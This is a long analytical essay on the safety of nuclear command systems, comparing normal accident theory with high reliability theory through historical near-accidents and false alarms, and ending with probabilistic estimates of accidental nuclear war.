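| Redundancy | Backups and overlapping checks make a reliable whole out of unreliable parts | Backups can fail together, hide faults and encourage people to take risks |
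| Decentralized authority with a strong culture | The people nearest a problem can act at once, and shared training leads them to act as their leaders would want | Tight coupling requires central control, and nobody can train for an event that nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Drills, simulations and the study of past mistakes make each failure less likely to recur | People hide or misdescribe mistakes that would embarrass them |

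In this theory, delegating authority depends on a shared culture. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor who sees a danger on deck can stop a landing. This works because years of training and shared habits have taught the sailor what counts as a danger. Military discipline allows commanders to trust decisions they have no time to review.

If the high reliability theorists are right, the archives should show that near-accidents were rare, that planned safeguards stopped them, and that the same fault seldom returned. If Perrow is right, they should show many strange combinations of small faults, some caused by the safeguards themselves, and organizations that were slow to learn from them. Neither theory implies that a nuclear war would already have happened.

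Sagan considered the American arsenal a favorable case for high reliability theory. Presidents and generals had strong reason to fear an accident, since they might die in the resulting war. The forces had generous budgets, several layers of checks, and disciplined crews who lived and trained largely apart from civilian society. Problems found there should therefore be stronger evidence against the theory than the same problems in an ordinary factory. Allison had similarly chosen a crisis that should have suited Model I.

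The case is less favorable in other ways. Bernstein's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* reports that the United States had about 27,000 nuclear weapons in October 1962. With that many, even a very low failure rate could produce some failures. Air traffic controllers can make planes wait when something looks wrong, but nuclear crews must be ready to fire on short notice. The Berkeley group studied aircraft carriers in peacetime, while most of Sagan's best evidence comes from an emergency.

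### Five incidents in October 1962

The Air Force had spread 161 interceptors across the northern United States to protect them from a surprise attack. Each had a single pilot and carried a nuclear air-to-air missile. Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the air base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which also alerted other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring mistake set off the klaxon for a Soviet attack instead. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the alert, so they assumed war had begun. Sagan told Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) that the pilots had started their engines when a commander telephoned Duluth, learned of the mistake and drove onto the runway with his lights flashing.

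The commander stopped the planes because he checked the alarm before trusting it. If he had been slower, they would have taken off and found no Soviet bombers. The more likely danger was probably that a frightened pilot would fire at an American plane. Sagan himself said it would have been "many steps to all-out nuclear war".

Before the crisis, the Air Force had scheduled a test launch of an Atlas intercontinental missile from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. During the alert, crews put nuclear warheads on the nine missiles around it but left the test equipment on this one. They launched it over the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October without further orders from Washington. In Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010), Michael Krepon wonders whether the base commander failed to see the danger or wanted to send the Kremlin a message.

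Officials in Washington had approved the test in advance, and nobody seems to have reconsidered it after the situation changed. A Soviet analyst using Model I could easily have taken the launch for a threat or the beginning of an attack. Krepon points out that the Soviet Union had no warning satellite in orbit that could have detected the launch. The Americans lacked a safeguard against this mistake and were protected partly by their opponent's less advanced technology.

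On 26–27 October, the Air Force was hurrying to ready its first Minuteman missiles at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana. Only one launch center was working, so no second crew could cast the vote that a launch normally needed. According to Sagan, officers and technicians improvised a way to launch from that center alone, and kept together equipment and codes that the rules required them to keep apart. The wing's commander later said that he could have launched a missile by himself.

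There is no sign that anyone thought of doing so. But the remaining safeguard was the good sense of a few officers, and the system it replaced had been designed so that nobody would have to rely on that. Unlike the mistake at Volk Field, this was a choice by the Air Force, which in Feaver's terms put "always" ahead of "never".

On 27 October, a U-2 collecting radioactive particles from Soviet nuclear tests strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia. It was on a routine mission that nobody had thought to cancel. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and American fighters left Alaska to escort it home. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear missiles in place of their usual ones, and the pilots again had physical control of the weapons. The two groups of fighters never met, and the U-2 reached Alaska. The next day Khrushchev complained to Kennedy that Soviet forces could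 easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber.

Just before nine in the morning on 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba would hit near Tampa, Florida, at 9:02. Someone was running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. Other radars that could have checked the report were not operating, and the office that usually warned Moorestown about passing satellites had taken on other work because of the crisis.

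NORAD learned that the report was false when nothing exploded in Florida. The air force had just turned this radar toward Cuba, and the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation notes that false alarms are more likely with any new system. A single reported missile would probably not have led Kennedy to start a nuclear war. But a country that plans to launch on warning gives up the chance to check an alarm by waiting to see whether a warhead lands.

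High reliability theorists could fairly cite some of these outcomes as evidence for their theory. The officer who telephoned Duluth, for example, was the person nearest the problem and used his own judgment. Sagan answers that the planned safeguards often failed, and that individual good sense, Soviet caution and luck made up for the failures. Robert McNamara came to a similar view. *13 days — and what was learned* (Reif, 2012) quotes him as saying, "We're damn lucky to be here."

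Most of these incidents would have meant little on their own, but they matter more because they happened within four days, while the people trying to manage the crisis knew little about them. According to a United States Institute of Peace report, Kennedy was "often only dimly aware" of what was happening away from the White House. If one of the incidents had ended in an explosion, he would have had to interpret the explosion without knowing how the incident began.

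### Thule, 1968

The Air Force had a warning radar at Thule, in northern Greenland, to detect Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. A sudden loss of contact with Thule could mean an attack or a broken cable. To tell the difference, the Air Force installed a "bomb alarm" that would report the flash of a nuclear explosion. It also kept a B-52 in the air nearby so that the crew could see whether the base was still there.

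The bomber had proved useful in November 1961, when Strategic Air Command lost contact with its warning sites. The supposedly separate communication lines all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated. Bomber crews across the United States prepared to take off, but a B-52 near Thule reached the base by radio and confirmed that nothing had happened.

On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out aboard a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule Air Base. The crew bailed out, and the empty plane passed over the base and crashed on the sea ice about seven miles away. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off but did not cause a nuclear explosion.

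Sagan asked what Strategic Air Command would have seen if a bomb had exploded with a nuclear yield at or near the Thule base. The radar and the communication lines would have gone dead, the bomb alarm would have reported a nuclear explosion, and the bomber's crew would not have answered the radio. These three sources, all intended to prevent a false warning, would together have indicated a Soviet attack. Officials would have had particular trouble guessing the real cause, because the maps of bomber routes that civilian leaders approved apparently did not show a flight over Thule.

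This is the clearest example of a safety device that could have caused the error it was meant to prevent. It is also partly hypothetical, because nobody received a false warning in 1968 and the full sequence required both a crash close to the base and a nuclear explosion. If the crash had only cut the lines, the result would have been more ambiguous. Wentworth, repeating the story of a late friend who worked there, says on a Cold War history site that the plane narrowly missed the building where the submarine cable came ashore. If this second-hand account is accurate, the crash came closer to causing at least a loss of contact than the seven miles suggest.

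According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, the United States stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air the day after the crash. To judge the benefit of the patrols, we would need to compare the false alarms they prevented, probably including one in 1961, with the danger of flying bombs over a warning radar for years. Sagan's archives contain neither number, but the example shows that planners should count both.

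### The submarine B-59

Sagan's book appeared before the best-known near-accident of the crisis became public. On 27 October 1962, American destroyers found the Soviet submarine B-59 in the Atlantic and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives used to signal it to surface. Washington had described this signal to Moscow, but the crew apparently never received the message. The Americans did not know that the submarine carried a nuclear torpedo.

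The main source for the order to prepare the torpedo is Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer who was aboard. He recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, was exhausted, could not reach Moscow and thought that war might have begun. Savitsky ordered his men to get the torpedo ready, but calmed down after speaking to Vasili Arkhipov and another officer. Orlov did not describe a formal vote, but in the popular version, which Arms Control Wonk repeats, three officers voted on whether to fire the torpedo and Arkhipov stopped them by voting no.

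Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky ever gave the order. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov placed the dangerous moment later, after the submarine had surfaced and American planes flew low over it, firing. Savitsky might have thought they were attacking him. Former officers have disagreed about whether a captain could have used the torpedo without permission from Moscow.

So B-59 is weak evidence that one man's vote prevented a nuclear war. It is better evidence that an American procedure meant to avoid a misunderstanding probably created one, because the submarine's crew had never heard of it. This is true whether or not Savitsky ordered anyone to load a torpedo.

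### Sagan's three mechanisms

In a 1995 conference abstract, *Limits of safety*, Sagan gives three reasons why organizations that manage nuclear weapons cannot be as safe as they hope. Adding safety devices to a complex organization often produces hidden common-mode failures. When systems are tightly coupled, the failure of one soon spreads to others. People in organizations also have interests of their own, which limit what they learn from accidents.

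Redundancy adds much less safety when a single cause can disable several safeguards at once. Suppose each of three safeguards fails one time in 100. If they fail independently, all three will fail together one time in a million. But if one in ten of each safeguard's failures has a cause that disables all three, they will fail together about one time in 1,000. A fourth safeguard vulnerable to the same cause would barely lower that rate.

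Safeguards may fail together because the people responsible for them share a habit, such as assuming that someone else will check. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, Sagan describes how ground crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under the wings of a B-52 in August 2007. Several people could have checked what the missiles were, but each assumed that someone else would. The pilots flew them to Louisiana without knowing what they were carrying. In all, the plane spent more than 24 hours on runways without the special guards that nuclear weapons require. Sagan uses the phrase "the problem of redundancy problem" to describe how each new precaution makes the system more complicated and its operators more confident.

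The evidence for tight coupling is more mixed. An alert connects bases, aircraft and radars that normally have little to do with one another, so an alarm set off by a bear in Minnesota could send pilots in Wisconsin to their planes. However, most of the chains of events in 1962 stopped because somebody had a few minutes to make a telephone call, or because NORAD could wait to see whether a predicted explosion happened. By Perrow's definition, this spare time was a sign of fairly loose coupling. The forces that Blair described in the 1970s, which could launch within minutes of a warning, fit the theory better.

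Sagan's best example of distorted learning in the *American Scholar* article is an accident near Damascus, Arkansas, on 18 September 1980. A young repairman dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced the skin of a Titan II missile, spraying fuel into the silo. The local commander wanted to open the silo and let out the vapor, but senior officers overruled him. When a mechanic, David Livingston, switched on a fan, a spark ignited the vapor. The explosion killed Livingston and threw the missile's nine-megaton warhead 200 yards from the silo. The Air Force said that nobody had ordered him to turn on the fan, but his partner strongly disputed this. The Air Force did not blame the missile's designers or the senior officers, and its secretary told reporters that the Titan was "a perfectly safe system to operate".

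Poor learning may also show up as repeated accidents. Purcell (1999), reviewing *The Limits of Safety*, notes that Sagan used the alert of October 1973 to see whether the military had learned from earlier mistakes. During that alert, mechanics repairing a klaxon at an air base in Michigan accidentally sounded the alarm for the whole base, and bomber crews started their engines before an officer recalled them. The incident was much like the one at Volk Field 11 years earlier. In 1979, 17 years after Moorestown, a tape simulating an attack again produced a false warning.

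But organizations sometimes do learn. After Damascus and other accidents, the United States replaced liquid fuel with solid fuel in its missiles, used explosives that are harder to set off by accident, and fitted warheads with devices that prevent a detonation in a fire. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories designed these devices and spent years persuading the Pentagon to install them. Air Force officials often objected because they thought the devices would make the weapons less ready. After the Thule accident, the United States changed its policy within a day. Thule and Damascus were both public embarrassments, whereas the incidents Sagan found in the archives had been secret. Outside pressure probably helps organizations learn, but a few cases are not enough to tell how much.

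### What the safe record is worth

No accident has caused a nuclear detonation or started a nuclear war. High reliability theorists may reasonably count this in their favor, because decades of handling thousands of weapons offered many chances for an accident. *Testing Organisation Man* (Craig, 2012) mentions an impressive example from around the time of the Cuban crisis, when American B-52s flew about 20 million miles on airborne alert without a reported accident.

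The record is weaker evidence about the chance of war than it looks. If the chance of an accidental nuclear war were 0.1% a year, the probability of 40 years without one would be about 96%. At 1% a year it would still be about 67%, so 40 years without such a war favor the lower figure by less than three to two. They are stronger evidence against a very high risk, since at 5% a year the probability would be only 13%.

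Perrow made a similar point about power plants. At the time of the Three Mile Island accident, the industry could claim 500 reactor-years of experience, but fewer than 35 of those came from reactors as large as the one that failed. The safety record of nuclear weapons also combines different systems, so we can learn little about the safety of missiles that crews can fire in minutes from years when most of the bombs were in storage.

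The *Journal of Contingencies and Crisis Management* published a special issue on the two theories in 1994. Bourrier credits Sagan with starting the debate, because he was the first to present the two groups as rivals. La Porte rejected that portrayal. He thought the Berkeley research continued Perrow's work by asking how some organizations manage to have fewer accidents than Perrow predicted. Perrow did not accept that the research grew out of his theory, and he suspected that the Berkeley researchers had "gone native" by spending too much time with the people they studied.

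Perrow's charge may be unfair to particular researchers, but both methods have a built-in bias. Researchers who watch a successful organization for a few years will rarely see a once-in-a-century disaster. Sagan worked from records of things that had gone wrong, which do not show how many faults ended harmlessly because a safeguard worked. Neither method by itself can establish an accident rate.

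Craig, writing in *International Relations*, largely accepts Sagan's account but draws a more pessimistic conclusion from it. Leaders learned during the Cold War that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, so he expects a future war between great powers is more likely to begin with an accident than with a leader who doesn't fear nuclear war. Every government relies on organizations, so a world of democracies would not be safe either. He argues that an accident will eventually start a war as long as rival states keep nuclear weapons and have crises.

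If the yearly risk stays at any fixed level above zero, war becomes almost certain over a long enough period. But if the risk starts at 1% and halves every decade, the total chance of war over all future time is only about 18%. Craig's conclusion that war will eventually happen therefore depends on organizations being unable to keep reducing the risk, which is what the two theories disagree about. The reason he gives for expecting this is that safety requires money and strict discipline, and both may decline when leaders stop worrying about war.

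Craig also criticizes Sagan's remedies, which were for the nuclear powers to improve their command systems and discourage other states from acquiring weapons. Craig thinks other countries will take expensive improvements as a sign that the nuclear powers intend to keep their arsenals forever, and will then be harder to persuade to do without their own. He prefers a world government strong enough to end the rivalry. His objection to expensive improvements seems a reasonable warning about how other governments may interpret a modernization program, but it is much weaker against cheap measures, such as checking the wiring of an alarm.

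### Could anything refute normal accident theory?

An accidental nuclear war would support Perrow's theory, but a long period without one would not refute it, because Perrow never says how soon an accident must come. Near-accidents don't settle the matter either, because Sagan sees them as evidence that the system is dangerous, while someone who trusts the system can say that the safeguards prevented an accident.

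Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory*, objects that the theory covers only a very small class of accidents and that its concepts are poorly defined. If nobody can measure complexity or coupling before an accident, anyone can decide afterward that the system had plenty of both. He also argues that later versions of the theory, which add the interests and power of groups, have replaced it instead of extending it. Perrow (2006), by contrast, titled his essay on Sagan's book *The limits of safety: the enhancement of a theory of accidents*.

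Hopkins has a good point about Sagan's third mechanism. Officials in a simple, slow organization can also hide their mistakes. If self-interest explains most of what Sagan found, his archives support a general theory of organizational politics and provide much less evidence about complexity and coupling.

High reliability theory has the same weakness. Bourrier says that the Berkeley group decided in advance which organizations counted as highly reliable, and that it never considered NASA one of them. If an organization loses the label whenever it has a disaster, no disaster can count against the theory. Rochlin had a related worry about the label, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better because it describes what an organization tries to do without implying that it succeeds.

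Both theories can be tested if their supporters say in advance what they expect particular comparisons to show. Among plants with similar budgets and equally careful managers, Perrow should expect more accidents where independent experts have rated the systems as more complex and tightly coupled. He should also expect some added safeguards to raise the accident rate. High reliability theorists should expect the same fault to recur less often in organizations with better training and reporting. Researchers could test these predictions on chemical plants or aircraft, which have many accidents to count. Nuclear forces are few, secret and unlike one another, so a statistical test is much harder.

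Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable is the least supported part of his theory. Understanding Society notes that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson addresses the same features of complex systems but is more confident than Perrow that engineers and managers can reduce the danger. Sagan's archives show that safeguards failed in ways their designers had not foreseen, and that secrecy and self-interest made some of those failures harder to correct. This evidence is compatible with Leveson's view because it does not show that every possible design would fail.

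In a *Sociological Forum* review, Lee Clarke wrote that Sagan's stories "drive a wooden stake" through the heart of rational deterrence theory. This goes too far, because none of the incidents shows that a leader would deliberately attack a well-armed rival. They do show that the forces that keep p high by standing ready to retaliate also add to q, the yearly chance of a war that nobody chose.

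## False alarms and estimates of the probability of war

Sagan's archives show that safeguards can fail in many ways, but not how often they fail. The United States did count false alarms for several years, so estimates of q usually start from them.

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of telephone conference for judging a warning. Duty officers held a missile display conference when a sensor picked up something that might be a launch. If NORAD's commander thought the threat might be real, a threat assessment conference brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The third level, a missile attack conference, would have brought in the president.

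In 1979 and the first half of 1980 there were 3,703 routine display conferences and another 147, roughly two a week, about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a threat assessment conference, and none to a missile attack conference. Two of the four came from inside the warning system, and the other two began with real objects. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a launch. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the projected path of one of them included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, as Odom (1980) reported in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*.

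### Four alarms

In *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, Forden discusses these two internal failures and two later alarms in Moscow. He thinks each of the four probably lasted less than ten minutes.

| Alarm | Cause | How far the alert went | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 9 November 1979 | Data from a simulated attack entered the live warning system | Missile crews received a warning, and at least ten fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
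| United States, 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip changed the numbers in routine messages | Missile crews received a warning, bomber crews started their engines, and a command plane took off in the Pacific | Sensors showed no missiles, and the command posts' screens disagreed |
| Soviet Union, 26 September 1983 | A satellite mistook sunlight on clouds for missile exhaust | The alarm reached the officer in charge of the satellite warning center | He judged it to be false |
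| Russia, 25 January 1995 | A Norwegian research rocket looked like a submarine missile on radar | President Boris Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase | Satellites probably showed no wider attack |

The 1979 alarm was the most convincing, because the software simulated a realistic mass attack that appeared on screens at all the main command posts. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* says the test data was on the system for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to judge that no attack was under way, while the Union of Concerned Scientists says it took six. Reporters heard that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because nobody could explain how the test software had reached the live display.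 NORAD's commander later admitted that the exact failure could not be reproduced.

The 1980 alarm began when a 46-cent chip started changing zeros to 2s in a message that NORAD sent constantly to check its lines to the other command posts. The message had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed more. The command's duty controller sent the bomber crews to their planes. NORAD's staff saw nothing unusual, but they had no display of what their computer was sending out.

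The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference mainly to end the incident, by making sure everyone knew there was no attack. But in a very clear example of Model II, calling the conference also triggered other procedures, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no threat.

A well-known story probably belongs to the same night. Robert Gates, a former CIA director, wrote that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. A third call, saying that other sensors showed nothing, came a minute before Brzezinski meant to telephone President Carter. The Archive's 2012 essay dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The later date fits better because Forden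 places the November alarm shortly before nine in the morning, and because 2,200 is the kind of number produced when zeros turn into 2s. If the later date is right, the alarm seemed real to Brzezinski when the command posts already doubted it.

In 1983, Soviet satellites watched for missiles rising over the edge of the Earth, where they would stand out against black space and clouds were less likely to cause confusion. But just after midnight one night, the sun, a satellite and the American missile fields lined up in a way the year-old system may never have encountered, and it reported several launches. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, did not report the alarm up the chain of command. He later said that a country starting a nuclear war would fire far more than five missiles. This account relies heavily on interviews with Petrov. Forden suggests that Soviet commanders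 might not have wanted to start a war because of a warning from one new system, so Petrov was not necessarily the last safeguard.

In 1995 scientists in Norway launched an unusually large rocket to study the northern lights. Russia had received notice of the launch, but the radar operators evidently had not, much as the crew of B-59 had never heard of the American signal to surface. To the operators, the flight resembled a Trident missile whose warhead would explode high up and blind Russian radars. The next day Yeltsin said that he had, for the first time, used the briefcase that connects the president to his military advisers. Forden writes that Russia was "poised, for a few moments at least," to launch everything. That seems too strong, since Forden is also fairly confident that Yeltsin's display showed no attack.

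### What NORAD learned between 1979 and 1980

According to the National Security Archive's summary, Sagan thought the two American alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the command system. Officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a careless operator and persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof".

Some of the record supports him. After November 1979 NORAD had strong reason to keep test data out of its live system, but test data entered it twice more within four months. On 5 March 1980 a computer at a new radar site treated a simulated target as real. The next day an operator in Australia put a switch in the wrong position and sent test data as a real warning. A general was monitoring both tests, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). The staff recognized both errors immediately, and no forces reacted. NORAD's remedy for the November failure,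 a separate site for testing software, did not begin operating until 29 September 1980.

The June alarm had a different cause from the November alarm, but the underlying weakness was similar. Both times, information that looked exactly like an attack report was passing through the live system for a harmless purpose, and one small fault was enough to make it seem real.

The organization did learn something. In June no fighters took off, and the president's command plane taxied but stayed on the ground. On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false warning recurred. Some bomber crews started their engines again, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that staff handled the warning without a threat assessment conference. NORAD then changed the format of the line-check message and installed a display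 of its outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command told its duty officers that under most conditions they should check NORAD's data against the sensors before alerting the crews.

The investigations also give limited support to the idea that poor organization caused the alarms. Hart and Goldwater found that four Air Force commands shared the management of the warning system, and that computers conceived in 1968 had entered service in 1979. They considered this bad management but found no evidence that it had contributed to the June alarms. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), Congress's auditors at the GAO similarly blamed divided management and unsuitable computers for years of delay, but attributed the alarms to procedural errors and software design. In 1985 the GAO put the cost of the repairs at over $16 million, and a summary of its testimony, *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment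 System*, says that false events had not stopped.

Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, doesn't quite fit Sagan's description. He told Carter that engineers could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests, and that some unrelated fault might cause another false alert. He was less cautious about the people reading the screens, and promised that these "human safeguards" left no chance of an irreversible step. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, was more worried, and wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

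### How close the alarms came to war

Investigators disagreed about how serious the same alarms were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was "in no way" close to starting a nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the data to be false. The GAO wrote in 1981 that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

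Scholars are similarly divided. Patricia Lewis and colleagues at the London research institute Chatham House reviewed 13 cases in *Too Close for Comfort* (2014) and concluded that individuals had several times prevented disaster by using their own judgment, sometimes against the rules. Co-author Benoît Pelopidas has since argued that luck played a part in these outcomes, and that officials and scholars who treat a good outcome as proof of control become overconfident. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser presents the whole arsenal as a system too complex for people to manage safely.

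Bruno Tertrais, a French strategic analyst, answered this literature in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017). He thinks that, in general, procedures and equipment worked as intended and leaders were cautious, and that sheer luck is a poor explanation for so many years without nuclear use.

The disagreement arises partly because some safeguards fail in a near-accident and others hold. Petrov's decision can be read as luck, because another officer might have passed the alarm on, or as good design, because the Soviet Union had put a trained person there to judge the computer's report. To choose between these readings, we would need to know how many of the officers who might have been on duty would have done the same, and we can infer very little about that from one man's decision.

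The American alarms are more informative, because people at several command posts had to judge whether they were real. Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for dismissing the June 1980 data: the sensors showed nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the screens in different places disagreed. The last two checks would not have helped in November 1979. The simulated attack followed a realistic pattern, and Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that it did not look like a local fault. That left only the check against the sensors, which worked. The June failure was safer because all three checks could expose it, although it embarrassed NORAD more.

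A safeguard that helps end one false alarm can also cause another. By Forden's account, satellites helped end three of the four alarms and caused the fourth. One side's precautions may also alarm the other. When reporters asked whether Soviet officers might react to American bombers preparing to take off, a defense official could say only that he hoped the Soviets had safeguards as good as America's.

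Estimates of the danger also depend on who makes them. In a review on the Nuclear Secrecy blog, the historian Alex Wellerstein highlights Schlosser's explanation for the contradictory official accounts of weapons accidents. The engineers responsible for safety worked far from the Air Force officers who handled the weapons, and after a while the Air Force stopped telling them about every accident. Wellerstein connects this to the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of a "certainty trough", in which people who build a technology know its weaknesses, those who use it have the most confidence in it, and outsiders have the least. Confident officers and alarmed activists may therefore both be sincere and still misjudge the risk.

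### Able Archer 83

Able Archer 83 was a NATO exercise in November 1983, six weeks after Petrov's alarm, in which commanders practiced the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. According to an account on the History News Network, some Soviet leaders and officers suspected the exercise concealed preparations for a real attack. The Soviet Union readied nuclear forces and put air units in East Germany and Poland on alert. Some historians consider the episode one of the most dangerous moments since 1962.

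A 1984 American intelligence estimate described the Soviet reaction as elaborate but concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent war. The historian Simon Miles went further in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing from archives of the Soviet Union's former allies that Soviet officials knew they were watching an exercise and did not expect an attack.

Both sides accept that some Soviet forces went on alert, so the dispute is about what Soviet leaders believed. Inferring the leaders' fear from the alert is a Model I argument. Under Model II, air units might have gone on alert because that was their routine response to a large NATO exercise, regardless of what anyone in Moscow thought. Miles is more persuasive about the leaders' beliefs than about the overall danger. If the satellite false alarm that Petrov handled had happened during those days, the officers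 on duty would have had to judge the warning while Soviet forces were already on alert.

### A fault tree for inadvertent war

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, estimate the yearly chance that the United States or Russia will launch missiles because it has mistaken a false alarm for an attack. They use a fault tree, a diagram with the disaster at the top and the events that could cause it underneath. Engineers also use fault trees to study accidents at nuclear power plants. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen to cause the disaster, and adds the rates of routes that could each cause it alone.

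In calm times, the main route requires a false alarm serious enough for a threat assessment conference, a decision to bring in the president, and the president's decision to launch. With λ for the number of such alarms a year, this gives

$$\text{wars per year} = \lambda \times p_{\text{president brought in}} \times p_{\text{launch}}$$

In a crisis, an alarm from a single sensor may be enough to lead to war if nobody can resolve it in time. If resolving an alarm takes y minutes on average, the chance that it is still unresolved after w minutes is $e^{-w/y}$. With an average of 3.5 minutes, about 75% of alarms are still unresolved after one minute and about 1% after 16 minutes. Missiles from submarines near the coast may leave a minute or less, so one of the paper's main recommendations is that both countries keep their submarines far from each other's shores. If both did so credibly, the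 median estimate of the probability of war would fall from 0.9% a year to 0.3%.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Display conferences about possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 0 or 2 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0% to 6% a year, most likely 2% | One to three crises in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
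| Chance of launch once the president is considering a false alarm | One in three on average in calm times, one in two in a crisis | One case in calm times, none in a crisis |

Barrett and colleagues ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from its range. The mean result was 2% a year and the median 0.9%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. If leaders never believe false alarms in calm times, the mean falls to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

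The last input in the table is the weakest. Barrett and colleagues' *Appendix and Supplement* treats the Norwegian rocket as the only known case in calm times. Their formula starts by treating every launch probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n alarms without a launch, the average estimate is 1/(n + 2), or one in three after one alarm and one in two after none. These figures mostly reflect a lack of data. If leaders would launch after only one such alarm in 100, the mean estimate would drop from 2% to roughly 0.05%.

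The formula also shows why near-accidents are hard to interpret. Fewer alarms mean less danger, but also less evidence that the next safeguard works. Barrett and colleagues use the formula to estimate the chance that a serious alarm reaches the president. If none of 30 alarms has done so, the estimate is 1 in 32, but if none of ten has, it is 1 in 12. With two thirds fewer alarms, the estimated number reaching the president therefore falls by only about a tenth.

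The model assumes that Soviet and Russian procedures resemble American ones, which would be a serious error if Podvig is right that the Soviet Union never had a launch-on-warning posture. The alarm counts stop in 1983 because NORAD has not released later ones. Barrett and colleagues place more weight on the ranges and trends than on any single number.

### Hellman's estimate

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, made a simpler estimate in 2008. He counted three events in 50 years, or 6% a year, that could have led to a crisis like the one over Cuba, and one of the three did. He put the chance that such a crisis leads to the use of a nuclear weapon at 10% to 50%, and gave the same range for the chance that this use leads to full-scale war. Multiplying these probabilities puts the risk of full-scale war by this route at 0.02% to 0.5% a year. Allowing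 for other routes, he thought the total risk was on the order of 1% a year.

The first two numbers come from history, but the last two are judgments, and they account for the whole width of the range. The increase from 0.5% to 1% depends on routes to war that he did not model. Barrett and colleagues also consider his crisis rate a simple extrapolation that is probably too high, because the Cold War dominates it. They note that his total is close to their own median of 0.9%, though his estimate covers every kind of nuclear war and theirs covers only one. The agreement is weak confirmation in any case, since they took their crisis rate from him.

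Figures like these are easy to misread. Vice reports Hellman's result as a 10% chance that a child will die from a nuclear weapon. A constant risk of 1% a year would imply about a 55% chance of a nuclear war within an 80-year life, while a 10% chance over the same period implies a risk of only 0.13% a year. Some people would survive such a war, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 55% and 10%.

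### What 77 years without nuclear war can show

The Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949, so by 2026 the world had gone 77 years with at least two nuclear states and no nuclear war between them. If the yearly probability of such a war is always p, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of this record is (1 − p)⁷⁷. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which the chance falls to 5%:

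$$(1 - p)^{77} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/77} \approx 3.8\%$$

The record is therefore consistent, at 95% confidence, with any yearly risk up to about 3.8%. Barrett and colleagues used the same test on the 37 years from 1975 to 2012 and found an upper limit of 8%.

If the probability of nuclear war is 1% a year, the chance of 77 years without one is 0.99⁷⁷, or about 46%, compared with about 93% if the probability is 0.1% a year. As in the 40-year example, this difference is only weak evidence for the lower estimate, and anyone who had good reasons to believe Hellman's estimate beforehand need not change their mind.

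The risk was almost certainly not constant. Suppose it was one in three in 1962 and 0.1% in every other year. The chance of 77 years without nuclear war would be about 62%, almost the same as with a constant risk of 0.6%, but the risk for next year would be 0.1% instead of 0.6%. The calculation therefore limits something like the average risk and gives little information about the present risk. The years are also not independent, because the same missiles, procedures and sometimes leaders carry over, and a bad scare may make everyone more careful.

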